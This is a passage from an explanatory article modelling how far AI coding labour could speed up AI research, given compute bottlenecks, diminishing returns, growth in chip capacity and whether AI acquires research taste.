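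Computing power will often limit progress more tightly than researchers' time does. With an α of 0.7 and the median ρ, unlimited coding labour makes experimentation at most 10 times as fast, and a million times today's coding labour makes it about 4 times as fast. Researchers' time could become the tighter limit only if compute matters less, as with an α of 0.5.

Within either limit, research could still become several times as fast, but there is less reason to expect the acceleration to compound. Suppose each generation of AI supplies 100 times as much coding labour as the last. With an α of 0.7, going from 100 to 10,000 times today's labour raises throughput by 59 per cent, the next hundredfold increase raises it by 41 per cent, and the one after that by 29 per cent. Ideas also get harder to find as software improves, and without better taste or more computing power, the gains from coding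 become too small to make up for this.

The cap is much higher for research that needs little computing power. If compute had a weight of 0.3, for example, the cap would be above 2,000. But the improvements such research can make, such as making a finished model run faster, are often limited. Cunningham and colleagues point out that code already using a chip at 50 per cent efficiency can at most double in speed. Similarly, if half of training compute goes to a step that AI can improve without limit and half to a step it can't improve, overall efficiency can at most double. AI research could therefore grow rapidly until the easier improvements run out.

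Progress could also keep accelerating under human direction if companies keep buying more chips. The world's total AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If a laboratory's experimental compute grew that fast and its coding labour were unlimited, its throughput would more than double each year even if its taste did not improve. Better AI could help pay for the chips by bringing in more revenue. This feedback loop depends on investors, power stations and chip factories, so it is likely to be slower than one that needs only better software.

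The period in which AI does the coding and only humans exercise judgement may be short if AI also acquires taste, which Anthropic thinks it may. Kwa suggests that coding and taste could be two ends of one range of skills, from small tasks to large ones. Under Kokotajlo's default settings as of December 2025, AI has the taste of a median AI company researcher by the time it makes coding about ten times as fast. Opus 5.5 has since overtaken the experts on TasteVal's narrow tasks, and no company has yet replaced all its programmers.
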